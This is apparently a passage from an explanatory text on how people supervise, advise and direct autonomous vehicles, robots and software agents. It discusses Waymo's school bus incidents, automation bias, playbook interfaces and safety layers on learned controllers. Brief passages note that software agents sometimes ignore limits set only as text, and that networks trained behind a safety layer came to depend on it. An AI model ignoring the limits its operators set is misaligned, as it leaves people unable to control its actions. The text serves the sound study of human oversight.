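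Herrmann derived the order by analysis, without testing it. Testing was difficult, Herrmann explains, because no complete interface of the proposed kind existed, and the events that call for intervention are rare and hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Until someone measures the effort, designers should expect the order to change from one machine to another. The order matters most for competence-aware systems, which learn when to ask for help and need to estimate how much effort each kind of help takes.

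The time available matters as well as the effort. When the robot heads for the drip tube, the operator has perhaps two seconds, enough to press stop but not to write a rule about drip stands. She can add the rule once the robot has stopped. An interface should therefore let her go straight to any of the four levels, because if she has to go through an assessment menu first, the robot will pull the tube out before she can press stop.

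### Whether scales of this kind mislead

Critics of these scales usually object that one number can't describe help, because help is not a single quantity. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) gives two weapons as examples. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, but a person chooses the target. A Samsung sentry gun finds targets by itself with motion detectors, but its movement and firing are not autonomous. Ranking one weapon above the other would hide which functions each performs by itself, which is the difference that matters most to the person in charge.

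Firlej and Taeihagh also cite a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little judgement. He might only press a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends. By the three questions, he has the final choice over each action but leaves the assessment to the machine. Sheridan and Verplank's level 5 would include both him and an operator who studied each target for an hour.

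A single task can also mix levels. Kortenkamp and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated space-station robot that had to pick up a light and stow it. In one mode, the robot asked before each basic action whether the person or the robot should perform it. In their example, the user chooses to do the grasping but moves the wrong arm and picks up a fire extinguisher. The robot monitors the user and waits until the user grasps the light with the correct arm. The user then lets the robot take over, and it stows the light alone. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), which proposes its own five-level scale, notes a similar overlap in guiding people with impaired vision, which combines conversation with shared control and blurs the line between supporting a person and acting with partial autonomy.

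Another problem is that levels with the same name can include different controls. Feng and colleagues give the level 5 observer an off-switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risks of agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the same five roles, but its observer can only monitor. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt the roles again and let the observer intervene. Someone told that an agent is at level 5 would therefore not know whether she could stop it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, even includes one in which the "consultant" is the AI and another in which it is the user.

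Safin and Balta think one scale leaves out something important, so they add a second for what the agent can read and change. It runs from working only with supplied text to making final changes in official records. An agent that scans new laws and posts summaries can run with little supervision, because it cannot alter any record. An agent that files contracts needs closer supervision, even if its user has the same role. They also point out that a person's approval doesn't make an action reversible. The delivery robot can easily come back from the wrong corridor, but it can't reinsert a drip it has pulled out of a patient's arm, even if a person approved the manoeuvre.

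Researchers also dispute the evidence behind the scales. These models are meant to predict how operators will perform at different levels of automation. In a reply to a critique by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They wanted research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems of people who design real workplaces.

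Defenders of levels answered part of this criticism long ago by dividing up the scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed each its own level of automation. Sheridan was partly revising his own work, since he had helped to devise the original ten levels. The model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. The sentry gun is easy to describe this way, with high automation in finding a target and low automation in firing.

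The steps between manual and automatic control also give designers options they might otherwise overlook. Designers had traditionally given each task entirely to the person or entirely to the machine, so *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared various levels of automation in a simulated control task. Automating the step of carrying out actions helped performance most during normal operation, but when the automation failed, people who had been removed from that step recovered less well. A designer who considered only average performance would have missed this trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint about artificial situations could also apply to this study, since the task was simulated.

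Levels can also be used to test for the least human involvement an agent needs. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding approvals, then consultation, and so on until it reaches a chosen success rate. The proposal assumes that each added kind of help includes the previous ones. That assumption is reasonable for writing reports but fits the delivery robot less well, since a robot might need a person to free its wheel but never to judge a blocked corridor.

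The objections count more heavily against using a scale to rank machines than against using it as a list of controls that one machine should offer. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues expected that astronauts and ground staff would want to control their rovers and life-support systems in more or less detail depending on the situation. Kortenkamp and colleagues similarly concluded that people must be able to change a robot's level of autonomy in the middle of a task. Designers can then use Johnson's coactive design, which examines a task one step at a time, to establish which controls each step needs. A hospital that buys a "level 4" delivery robot still has to find out whether a nurse on the ward can stop it while the operator in the basement is busy with another robot.

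## Helping the agent assess the situation

An assessment exchange has five steps but often takes only a few seconds. The agent detects that it is unsure, chooses a question, and sends the operator some evidence. The operator answers, and the agent weighs the answer against its own perception before acting. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, calls its version remote assistance, meaning advice given from afar to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. Its *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend.

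### From doubt to answer

Waymo's cars decide when to ask a human operator for help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), no operator continuously watches a vehicle or a group of vehicles. A pool of about 70 on-duty operators responds to requests from a fleet of 3,000. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that a car may ask even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra safeguard, and that each request goes to an operator certified for that type of question. He added that advice arrives on average within "a matter of seconds", and that the car usually resolves the question itself before anyone replies.

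When nobody is watching, operators cannot catch the errors that Jalaeian and colleagues warned about, which the agent does not detect. Waymo's cars had roughly this kind of fault in autumn 2025. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped or slowed for a school bus with its signals on, wrongly inferred that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of its way. Waymo reported the fault to the road-safety regulator in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and nothing in the report suggests that the cars requested help before driving on.

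A car that detects its own uncertainty has to ask a question that someone new to the scene can answer. In one of Waymo's examples, the cones at a construction site stand in an unusual pattern, and the car asks which lane they are meant to close. A person can often see this at a glance. But the question assumes that the cones close a lane. If workers have only left them at the roadside, an operator who can choose only "left" or "right" has no correct answer to give. The flooded taxi could make a worse mistake by asking whether the man in the orange jacket is directing traffic, because a correct "yes" would give it no information about the depth of the water.

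Waymo's operators get live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D scene of what the car perceives, and they can rewind the feeds. Glare, a dirty lens or a lorry in the way can obscure the camera pictures. The 3D scene is tidier, but it may omit objects that the car has missed. An operator who looks mainly at the 3D scene therefore has little independent check on the car's interpretation. Rewinding helps with anything that changes from moment to moment, such as a flashing light that is dark in the current picture.

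Evidence also goes out of date, and how quickly depends on the question. A lane closure may last all morning, while a gap in the traffic may close before the answer arrives. McNamara wrote that Waymo does not design these requests for collision avoidance, which the car handles alone.

The operator then has to answer without having followed the journey. Waymo trains its operators partly on recordings of real events and recertifies them every six months. It measures their correctness and handling time, and immediately suspends their certification for mistakes. The two measures may conflict on a hard question, because watching the video again could improve the answer but would take longer. McNamara did not explain how Waymo balances them.

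### The school bus in Austin

In January 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus after an operator gave it a wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, an Austin school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms on the driver's side were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and to remain stopped. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

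A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way, in the left of the two eastbound through-lanes, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the answer came, a fourth car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane. An operator in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and there was no crash.

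The Waymo car handled the first step well by stopping and asking for help while other drivers were going past. The operator's answer was wrong, but the car may have made the mistake more likely by combining two questions in one. An operator could say "no" because the vehicle did not look like a school bus or because its signals seemed to be off. The car cannot tell from a one-word reply which reason the operator had, or whether the operator was unsure.

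The NTSB's account does not explain why the operator answered "no" or describe what was on the screen, so any explanation is a guess. The lights could have looked dark in a single frame between flashes, although the stop arms should still have been visible from a good angle. Four cars driving past may also have made it look as if the bus was not loading.

The operator's distance from Austin is probably not the explanation. Markey's office, which examined the companies' use of remote operators in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, asked whether this operator held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. About half of Waymo's operators work in the Philippines on local licences, but this one was in Michigan. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres. If the bus had its signals on throughout, an image a fraction of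 a second old would still have shown them.

### Where the inquiries stand

The car's mistake was one of many around school buses. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more.

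The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its first inquiry in October 2025. The file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, cites a media report of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating at certain times, and Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask the company whether it had done so or planned to.

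Waymo updated its software between 5 and 17 November 2025, then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. With the update, a car no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. But this rule helps only if the car registers that the signals are on, and two months later the operator in Michigan told a car that they were not. The update therefore did not remove the risk from an operator's wrong answer.

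Two days after the January incident, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March, as Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall fixed the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports these details and notes that the total number of incidents is not public. It also reports Waymo's statement that its cars have received no citations since March.

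NHTSA found that most incidents came after the update, so the update did not end them, but this doesn't show that they became more frequent. The fault that Waymo fixed had been widespread for only about two months, while the period after the update was probably much longer, and Waymo's fleet may have driven more miles during that period. NHTSA would have to publish incidents per mile, or per encounter with a stopped bus, to settle this. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy was adequate.

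The NTSB has not announced a probable cause for the January incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or later. Until then, nobody outside the investigation can say how many of the other incidents involved an operator's answer.

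### Whether an agent can ignore a bad answer

Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote operators, and his office concluded that all of them claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Most of the letters contain this claim in some form. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's driverless trucks would not accept an unsafe recommendation. Zoox wrote that even if its operators were looking at stale information, its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Tesla's letter lists conditions for accepting remote commands, such as a good connection and a low speed, but does not claim that the car can recognise bad advice.

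Markey's office thought the Austin incident cast doubt on the companies' assurance. The incident does contradict the broad version, because the car received a wrong answer, acted on it and broke the law. It doesn't contradict a narrower version, that a car can delay or refuse to follow bad advice when it has its own evidence that the advice is bad. McNamara's letter cites a video in which a Waymo car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Motional, another of the seven companies, gives the example of a car that refuses to proceed because it detects an object in its planned path.

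In Austin, the car asked the operator about the thing that made the manoeuvre illegal. If it asked because its own perception was inconclusive, it had little evidence for checking the answer. Zoox's car similarly gets its information about "reality" only from its sensors and maps. The right to reject advice therefore protects well when the agent can detect the danger itself, but much less when it has asked the operator what it is looking at. The car's path in Austin may also have been clear. The danger near a loading bus is that a child may step out a moment later, so a check for obstacles could pass while the manoeuvre was still unsafe.

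An agent can still allow for operator error. Suppose a car stops for 1,000 possible school buses, each time estimating from its own perception a 90 per cent chance that the bus's signals are on, and that operators asked whether they are on answer correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the car's estimate is sound, the signals are on in 900 cases, and operators wrongly answer "no" in 45 of them. The signals are off in the other 100, and operators correctly answer "no" in 95. Of the 140 "no" answers, 45 are wrong, which is almost a third. If the car's estimate had been 50 per cent, only one "no" in 20 would be wrong.

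These numbers are invented, but they show that an operator who is usually right can still leave the car with a large risk. How much risk is acceptable depends on how bad each mistake would be. If driving past a loading bus is a thousand times worse than waiting for no reason, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are on is below about one in a thousand. In either case, a single "no" leaves the chance well above that. The car should keep waiting until it detects the stop arms folding in or the bus moving off, or it should ask someone else. A second opinion adds less than it seems to when both operators are looking at the same poor picture.

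Giving the operator's answer too little weight also does harm. If a car requests help identifying which lane the cones close and then doesn't use the reply, it will sit in the road and hold up traffic, and the operator's time will be wasted. The right weight depends on whether a wrong answer can be corrected in time. If the operator picks the wrong lane, the car will probably detect the cones or the workers ahead and stop again, but a wrong answer about a school bus may lead to an injury before anyone can correct it.

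Koopman thinks calling the operator's help "advice" understates it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is completing part of the driving task, and is in that sense a driver. He says this happened in a reported Waymo mishap. Waymo told a Senate committee that an operator's answer is "just one additional input". Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer, yet the person pressing it is driving.

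Waymo's operators have much less control than someone with a pedal, since they only answer occasional questions and the car can reject their answers. But Koopman's argument fits the Austin case well. In assessment, the agent is supposed to choose the action. If its software treats "no" as an instruction to go, the operator has in effect made the choice, possibly without realising it. The operator in Michigan might have looked longer if the button had been labelled "drive past this bus".

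### Asking without steering the answer

Operators can also make mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, even when better evidence is available. This is a risk in assessment because some agents send a suggestion along with their question. Motional's letter to Markey describes cars that send a proposed plan for the operator to approve or replace, and May Mobility's operators approve choices the vehicle proposes.

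Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured this bias among radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale, and next to each image they showed a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 per cent to just under 46 per cent.

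Experience helped, but even the experts did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. Reading an X-ray is different from judging a street, and a system that is wrong in 12 out of 40 cases would be too unreliable to keep using in a robotaxi. But operators would not necessarily be better at catching rarer errors, given the automation conundrum.

In the Austin case, the car had stopped and prompted the operator to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. If the prompt favored either answer, it was "yes", but the operator answered "no", so automation bias doesn't obviously explain the mistake. A clearer question or a better view might have prevented it, but removing every suggestion from the screen might not have.

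An agent that needs an independent judgement should ask for it before showing its own. For the school bus, it could play several seconds of camera video and ask what the red lights are doing, with the choices "flashing", "off" and "can't tell", then ask the same about the stop arms. The screen would show the car's own interpretation only after the operator had answered, using the side-by-side comparison that Jalaeian and colleagues recommend. If the two differed, the car would stay where it was while the operator looked again or a colleague took over the question.

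There is some evidence that asking people for their own judgment before showing them an AI's advice makes them less likely to rely on wrong advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, most of them with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these three designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing them the advice and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chose its operators' screens by asking which ones they liked could therefore end up with screens that do less to prevent reliance on wrong advice.

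The extra step also takes time, which is easier to justify when the car is waiting safely than when it is blocking an ambulance. "Can't tell" is useful only if operators aren't penalized for choosing it. If a manager counts it as an unresolved or slow request, operators will learn to guess.

A completely neutral question can leave out something the operator needs to know. If the screen shows only a picture and a question about some red lights, she may not realise that children could be about to cross the road. The agent can tell her what is at stake, without hinting at the answer it expects, by saying that the car will wait if the lights are flashing and drive past the bus if they are off.

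## Directing the agent through goals, plans and limits

The passenger in the flooded taxi may have a train to catch, which the car cannot detect. An operator who directs the car can act on such information while the car keeps driving.

She can change six things. The examples below use the hospital delivery robot.

| What changes | Form of the command | What the agent must do before carrying on |
|---|---|---|
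| Goal | "Take the antibiotics to Ward 6 instead" | Check that its battery will last, drop the old destination, and plan from where it is now |
| Order of tasks | "Antibiotics first, linen afterwards" | Put the current task down safely and record how to resume it |
| Route or plan | "Use the east corridor" | Check that it fits through, and report any change in arrival time |
| Resources | "Leave the large lift free for patients" | Give up the lift if it has called it, and check that it can still finish the job |
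| Permitted actions | "Keep out of the isolation bay" | Remove every planned step that breaks the limit, and leave if it is already inside |
| Reporting | "Call me if you will be over five minutes late" | Start tracking the condition, and call at once if it is already true |

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, compares commands of this kind to delegating work to a subordinate, and defines the duty each one creates. An unmanned vehicle given a goal must reach it by any means available, while one given a plan must follow the steps whatever the outcome. The operator can also tell the vehicle what to avoid or include. In all these cases, the vehicle must report if it cannot comply. She can also give it a policy, which Miller defines as a statement of relative priorities, and the vehicle then satisfies those priorities as well as it can.

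Whether an operator gives an agent a goal or a plan matters a great deal when something unexpected happens. A robot told to deliver antibiotics by three o'clock can turn round if a queue of trolleys delays it in the east corridor, but a robot told to use that corridor must stay in it even if the antibiotics will be late. An operator who cares about the deadline but specifies a route therefore has to notice the queue herself.

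### Rules set while the agents work

One operator cannot give separate commands to twenty vehicles during a crisis. *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes a way for a supervisor to set rules for a whole group of agents and change them while the agents are working. The prototype, TIGER, ran in a simulation of a major hurricane in Central America. Each software agent controlled a truck or a helicopter, surveyed roads and towns, and responded to emergencies. The agents acted independently except where a rule applied.

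Some rules specify when the agent must ask its supervisor. A permission requirement names actions that need approval, such as "Obtain permission before abandoning survey tasks with Priority > 3." A consultation requirement passes a decision to the supervisor, such as where to put a staging base. Strategy preferences instead influence choices that the agent still makes. For example, the supervisor might want agents to contact aid organisations for information before sending vehicles to towns on the west coast.

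An agent in TIGER repeatedly lists the plans that fit its situation, ranks them and selects the best. Before acting, it checks that plan against the permission rules. Each rule specifies the circumstances and the kind of action it covers. Designers label every plan with features such as "abandon" or "postpone" so that a rule can identify the plans it covers. If the supervisor refuses permission, the agent works down its list until it finds a plan that is allowed or has none left.

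A refusal is therefore a rather imprecise way to direct the agent, because it includes no reason. Suppose the supervisor won't let a truck abandon its survey of a town that has lost its phone lines. The truck's next-best plan may be to postpone the survey, which it can do without asking because the rule covers only abandoning it. The town would then still have to wait.

The supervisor could also adjust how much the agents reported. Myers and Morley expected her to want detailed periodic reports at first, while she was learning about the disaster. In a crisis she might replace these reports with short summaries and immediate updates on a few activities.

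Their approach is limited in unexpected events because the rules only choose among plans that the agent already has. The framework assumes that those plans are enough to do the job without human help. If nobody has written a plan for a collapsed bridge, the rules cannot create one. Myers and Morley saw the appeal of letting people define new behaviour during a mission, but warned that this could create incorrect or dangerous abilities.

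### Changing course in the middle of a task

An agent that receives a new direction mid-task has to pause, check that the change is feasible, replan, and confirm what it will now do. A helicopter can pause by hovering, but a taxi halfway across a junction has to clear it before stopping.

Early rules in TIGER handled interruptions badly because they could only exclude plans. Suppose the supervisor has told agents to take on medical emergencies involving more than five people, and one occurs while every vehicle is busy. The plans for taking it on need a free vehicle, so the only plan left is to ignore the emergency, which the rule forbids. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, fixed this by letting an agent combine the plan the supervisor wanted with pausing or ending its current task to free its vehicle. The agent considered this only if the new task had at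 least as high a priority as the current one and the current one was not nearly finished.

An agent that ends a task early may have to clean up before it starts another. A truck that has already loaded supplies for one town, for example, may have to drop them at a local depot for another agent to deliver before it can go to an emergency. Computer systems often deal with interruptions by returning to a saved earlier state, but a truck cannot undo an hour of driving. It needs what Myers and Morley call forward recovery, a set of actions that takes it from its current state to a safe one. The right actions depend on how far the task has gone and what else is happening, so in the worst case every situation needs its own method. Myers and Morley wrote the methods for TIGER by hand, which was practical only because its tasks had fewer than five parts and did not affect each other.

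The operator needs confirmation so she knows how her change will affect the task, but it is easy to leave out because the agent can work without it. If the robot replies "East corridor, arriving 3:10", she can see that her change will make the antibiotics ten minutes late.

### Calling a play

A football captain calls a play and leaves the players to fill in the details. Miller's playbook interface applies this idea to unmanned vehicles. The operator calls a named play, then adjusts as much of the detail as she wants.

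In a prototype for planning combat aircraft missions, the operator first chose one of three plays, such as "airfield denial". This play required the aircraft to fly in, attack and fly out, and they might have to suppress air defences as well. The operator still had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, mostly by clicking on a map. She could then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the software, or specify parts of the plan herself. For the flight in, for example, she could choose a tight or dispersed formation and add detail down to the basic manoeuvres that the aircraft could perform by themselves. The planner checked whether her choices could work together and reported problems, such as a target too far away for the fuel on board. In extreme cases, five selections were enough to plan a mission for several aircraft.

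*Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) lists better situation awareness, more balanced workload and better overall performance among the possible benefits of this flexibility. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested the idea by having people supervise up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, manual control or both (*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*). A later military system, IMPACT, uses plays to let one operator control air, ground and sea vehicles together. When the operator calls for air surveillance of a building, an agent recommends a vehicle based on factors such as travel time and fuel (*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, 2022).

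Plays are less obviously suited to unexpected events. The airfield prototype planned missions before take-off, and Miller described using plays in real time as a current challenge. For instance, an aircraft that is already circling should skip the take-off step when it receives a new play. Someone must also have already written a play that roughly fits the event. Miller intended to let users create their own plays but had not built that feature, and conceded that delegating to a poorly matched subordinate can cause more work than it saves.

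### Waypoints for a stuck vehicle

Sometimes the operator can see a way out that the vehicle can't find. Suppose a taxi stops behind a parked lorry that is blocking its lane. The operator can mark waypoints, which are positions for the taxi to pass through in order, to lead it around the lorry and back into its lane. The taxi checks that it fits, works out the steering and speed between the points, and shows her the path. Once she confirms it, the taxi drives the path and keeps checking for other road users.

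The car must also be allowed to wait, as the Waymo car did when it held back from a suggested route because of a cyclist.

But waypoints only specify where the car should go. If the car has stopped because its rules forbid crossing the solid centre line, it must reject any path on the far side of that line. The operator then needs a second control that permits the crossing once, for this lorry only.

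Operators can also use waypoints to send an agent to look at something. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020), which describes a rescue drone system designed with emergency responders, gives the example of an operator who sends a drone to check a report from social media. Often the operator doesn't need to specify the path. Victims in a river tend to get caught in tree roots on the outer banks, so rescuers can mark these spots and let the drones reorganise the search themselves, flying lower or slower where needed.

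### Adjustable limits around a learned pilot

Myers and Morley's agents chose from plans that people had written and labelled. Many newer agents learn their behaviour instead, which affects what an operator can change. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in STARS, a US Air Force Research Laboratory programme developing satellites that fly around another spacecraft to inspect it. A neural network chooses each movement, and a separate safety layer checks the choice before the thrusters fire. The team found far more ways for an operator to direct the safety layer than the network.

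The reason lies in how the two parts store what they do. In the safety layer, each limit is an explicit formula. Engineers write it as a function *h* of the satellite's current state, which is zero or more when the satellite respects the limit. For a minimum distance of 50 metres, to take a made-up figure, *h* is the distance minus 50. When the network proposes an action *u*<sub>des</sub>, the layer looks for the action *u* that makes

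‖*u*<sub>des</sub> − *u*‖²

as small as possible while keeping every *h* from falling below zero. A safe proposal therefore goes through unchanged, and the layer alters an unsafe one as little as it can. If the operator changes 50 to 100, the next calculation uses the new number. She can also switch a limit off or move it up the list of priorities. (Some limits, such as total fuel use, don't fit this form, and for those the layer switches to a backup controller.)

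The network has no comparable number to change. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, with rewards for inspecting the target and for other behavior its trainers wanted. The balance between speed and fuel was part of those rewards, and after training it is spread across the whole network. The STARS interface therefore lets the operator choose among networks trained beforehand, some that use less fuel and some that are more aggressive. Once she has picked one, she has few ways to direct it.

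Learned controllers can be made adjustable. The team also trained a network across many weightings of the mission's aims so that an operator could set the balance during flight. The network followed the weightings it was given and used much less fuel than ordinary networks. Hobbs and colleagues left it out of the interface because the method was not yet mature enough.

Adjustable limits also do not let operators fully direct the satellite. Operators can use them to keep it away from something, but not to make it inspect the damaged panel first. Switching off a limit may reveal that the network never learned to stay within it. In training experiments, networks protected by the safety layer came to depend on it in risky situations, unless the trainers penalised them each time it intervened.

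In laboratory tests that used small drones in place of satellites, changes made through the interface altered the system's behaviour in real time. The planned study with experienced spacecraft operators had not yet taken place, so nobody had shown that people would change the right limits under pressure.

### MITRE's checklist

A buyer or designer who wants to know whether a system offers enough direction can start with McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, which MITRE published for system developers. Its requirements for directability come down to these:

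- The operator can change the system's priorities and redirect its tasks, resources and attention.
- She can stop it, override it, and take partial or full manual control.
- She can exceed its normal operating limits when she judges this necessary.
- She can quickly recognise a problem and intervene while the system is still working on a solution.
- She can correct its default assumptions, revise the problem it is solving and try out "what if" cases.
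- She can enter constraints in enough detail to express what she needs, or point the system at one part of the problem.
- She can tell which level of automation suits the situation, and switch levels quickly.

The requirements for adaptability concern how well the system copes when the situation changes:

- It has several ways to recognise an unexpected situation, and several ways to recover from the same problem.
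- Both the system and the operator can update the description of the problem as details emerge.
- Its plans hold some resources and options in reserve.
- It adjusts to the operator's workload, and helps with functions she seldom uses.
- It fails gradually enough for her to respond, and she can run things manually if it fails completely.
- It keeps itself safe if she is absent or gives it wrong information.

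One of the guide's more useful examples is plan locking, in which the operator marks the parts of a plan that must not change, such as the position of certain equipment, and the software replans around them. Without a lock, the software may rearrange the rest of the plan when the operator asks it to correct one leg of a route.

The requirement about exceeding normal limits is the hardest to accept as it stands, because it would let an operator push a satellite past the limits that the STARS layer enforces. The guide calls for automation always to remain subordinate to the operator, yet it also advises designers to consider giving automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions. McDermott and colleagues intend the list as a starting point for designers to tailor, so each team has to decide which limits an operator may exceed.

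The rescue drones show why no single rule suits every situation. A drone with a low battery normally flies home. But if it has found someone who fell overboard, and no other rescuer is near, Agrawal and colleagues would have it stay, land in the water when the power runs out and serve as a beacon. An operator may have good reasons to overrule either behaviour. If the operator could not override the battery limit, the drone might fly home and the victim might be lost.

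### Directing software agents

Someone using an AI agent to write code or arrange travel can direct it before it starts, while it runs, or through standing instructions that apply to every job.

Before it starts, the agent can show its plan as a list of steps, and the user can delete, reorder or rewrite them. Changes are easiest at this point because the agent hasn't acted yet. Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, using a disaster game played outdoors. Players on foot had to rescue targets from a spreading, simulated radioactive cloud. A planning agent paired the players and assigned them targets. In one field trial, the agent sent its instructions straight to the players, while headquarters watched and could step in. In another, headquarters received each plan first and could edit it before approving it.

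The coordinators worked successfully with the agent in most cases, inspecting its plans and correcting them. Fischer and colleagues concluded that having a person review plans before they reach the players may be the better design when unforeseen problems are likely, because the agent cannot detect that a player is tired or a road is blocked. They based this on close study of video and game logs, which is stronger evidence about how people handle a plan than about how much their edits improve results.

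To replan quickly, their agent calculated alternatives in advance for every combination of players who might refuse. Each target needed two players, so one refusal upset the plan for other people too, and working out a new plan from scratch was slow.

When a user redirects a software agent mid-run, the agent may have to revise work it has already finished. Suppose an agent is halfway through a report when the user tells it to use last year's sales figures instead of this year's. The agent has to reach a sensible stopping point, work out which finished steps relied on this year's figures, and redo them. If it has already emailed a client a chart based on those figures, it should also tell the user that the wrong version has gone out, and perhaps draft a correction for her to send.

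A standing instruction such as "never email a client without showing me first" can be either text that the agent reads with each task or a rule in the software that carries out the agent's actions. Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues point out in *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* that a policy does not need the cooperation of the component it regulates. This is true only of the software rule, and agents sometimes ignore limits that exist only as text. But the software rule is crude. It can hold back every message to an outside address, but it can't distinguish a blunt reply from a tactful one. Users are therefore better off putting firm limits in the software and matters of taste in the text.

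### Ambiguous and conflicting directions

"Avoid Mill Street" could apply to the flooded block or the whole road, and either until the water drains or permanently. TIGER's rules were less ambiguous because each had to specify when it applied. "When in radio contact, consult when selecting locations for staging bases" implies that an agent out of contact chooses for itself. People seldom give this much detail in ordinary speech, but the taxi can fill in the gaps and state its assumptions in a message such as "Avoiding Mill Street between the bridge and the station until six." If the message is right, the operator doesn't have to reply, as she would to a question.

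Directions can also contradict each other, especially if the operator gave one of them hours ago. Myers and Morley gave each strategy preference a priority and had the agent score each option by adding the priorities of the preferences it satisfies and subtracting those of the preferences it violates. For example, "take on large medical emergencies" might have priority 5 and "don't abandon surveys" priority 3. A truck that abandons its survey for an emergency then scores 5 − 3 = 2, and one that ignores the emergency scores 3 − 5 = −2. Pausing the survey to handle the emergency and returning to it later satisfies both preferences and scores 5 + 3 = 8, so the truck does that.

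Adding up priorities works for preferences but is dangerous for limits, because several minor preferences can together outweigh a limit. If "keep off flooded roads" has priority 5, and three minor preferences, each with priority 2, favour the flooded road, that road scores 6 − 5 = 1 and the detour scores −1, so the truck takes the flooded road. A limit that must hold must be kept out of the sum, as it is in the STARS safety layer.

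When more than one person gives orders, the agent also needs a rule for whose wishes count for more. Miller describes a military network that divides scarce bandwidth according to how important commanders rate each request. In one example, a junior commander rates a request at 0.9, but her superior rates it at 0.5, and the superior's figure replaces hers. The commander above them both rates it at 0.7 and has chosen to average that with the 0.5, so the request ends up at 0.6. The junior commander may never learn why her urgent message was slow unless the system shows her the calculation.

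Two instructions can each seem reasonable when the operator gives them but conflict later, for example if they lead two agents to need the same lift twenty minutes afterwards. Myers and Morley set this type of conflict aside because software could not reliably detect it in advance. For contradictions that the agent does detect, they suggested that the supervisor set rules beforehand for common cases, such as interrupting a task only for one of higher priority, and that the agent ask her about the rest.

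## Correcting the agent by stopping, changing or undoing its actions

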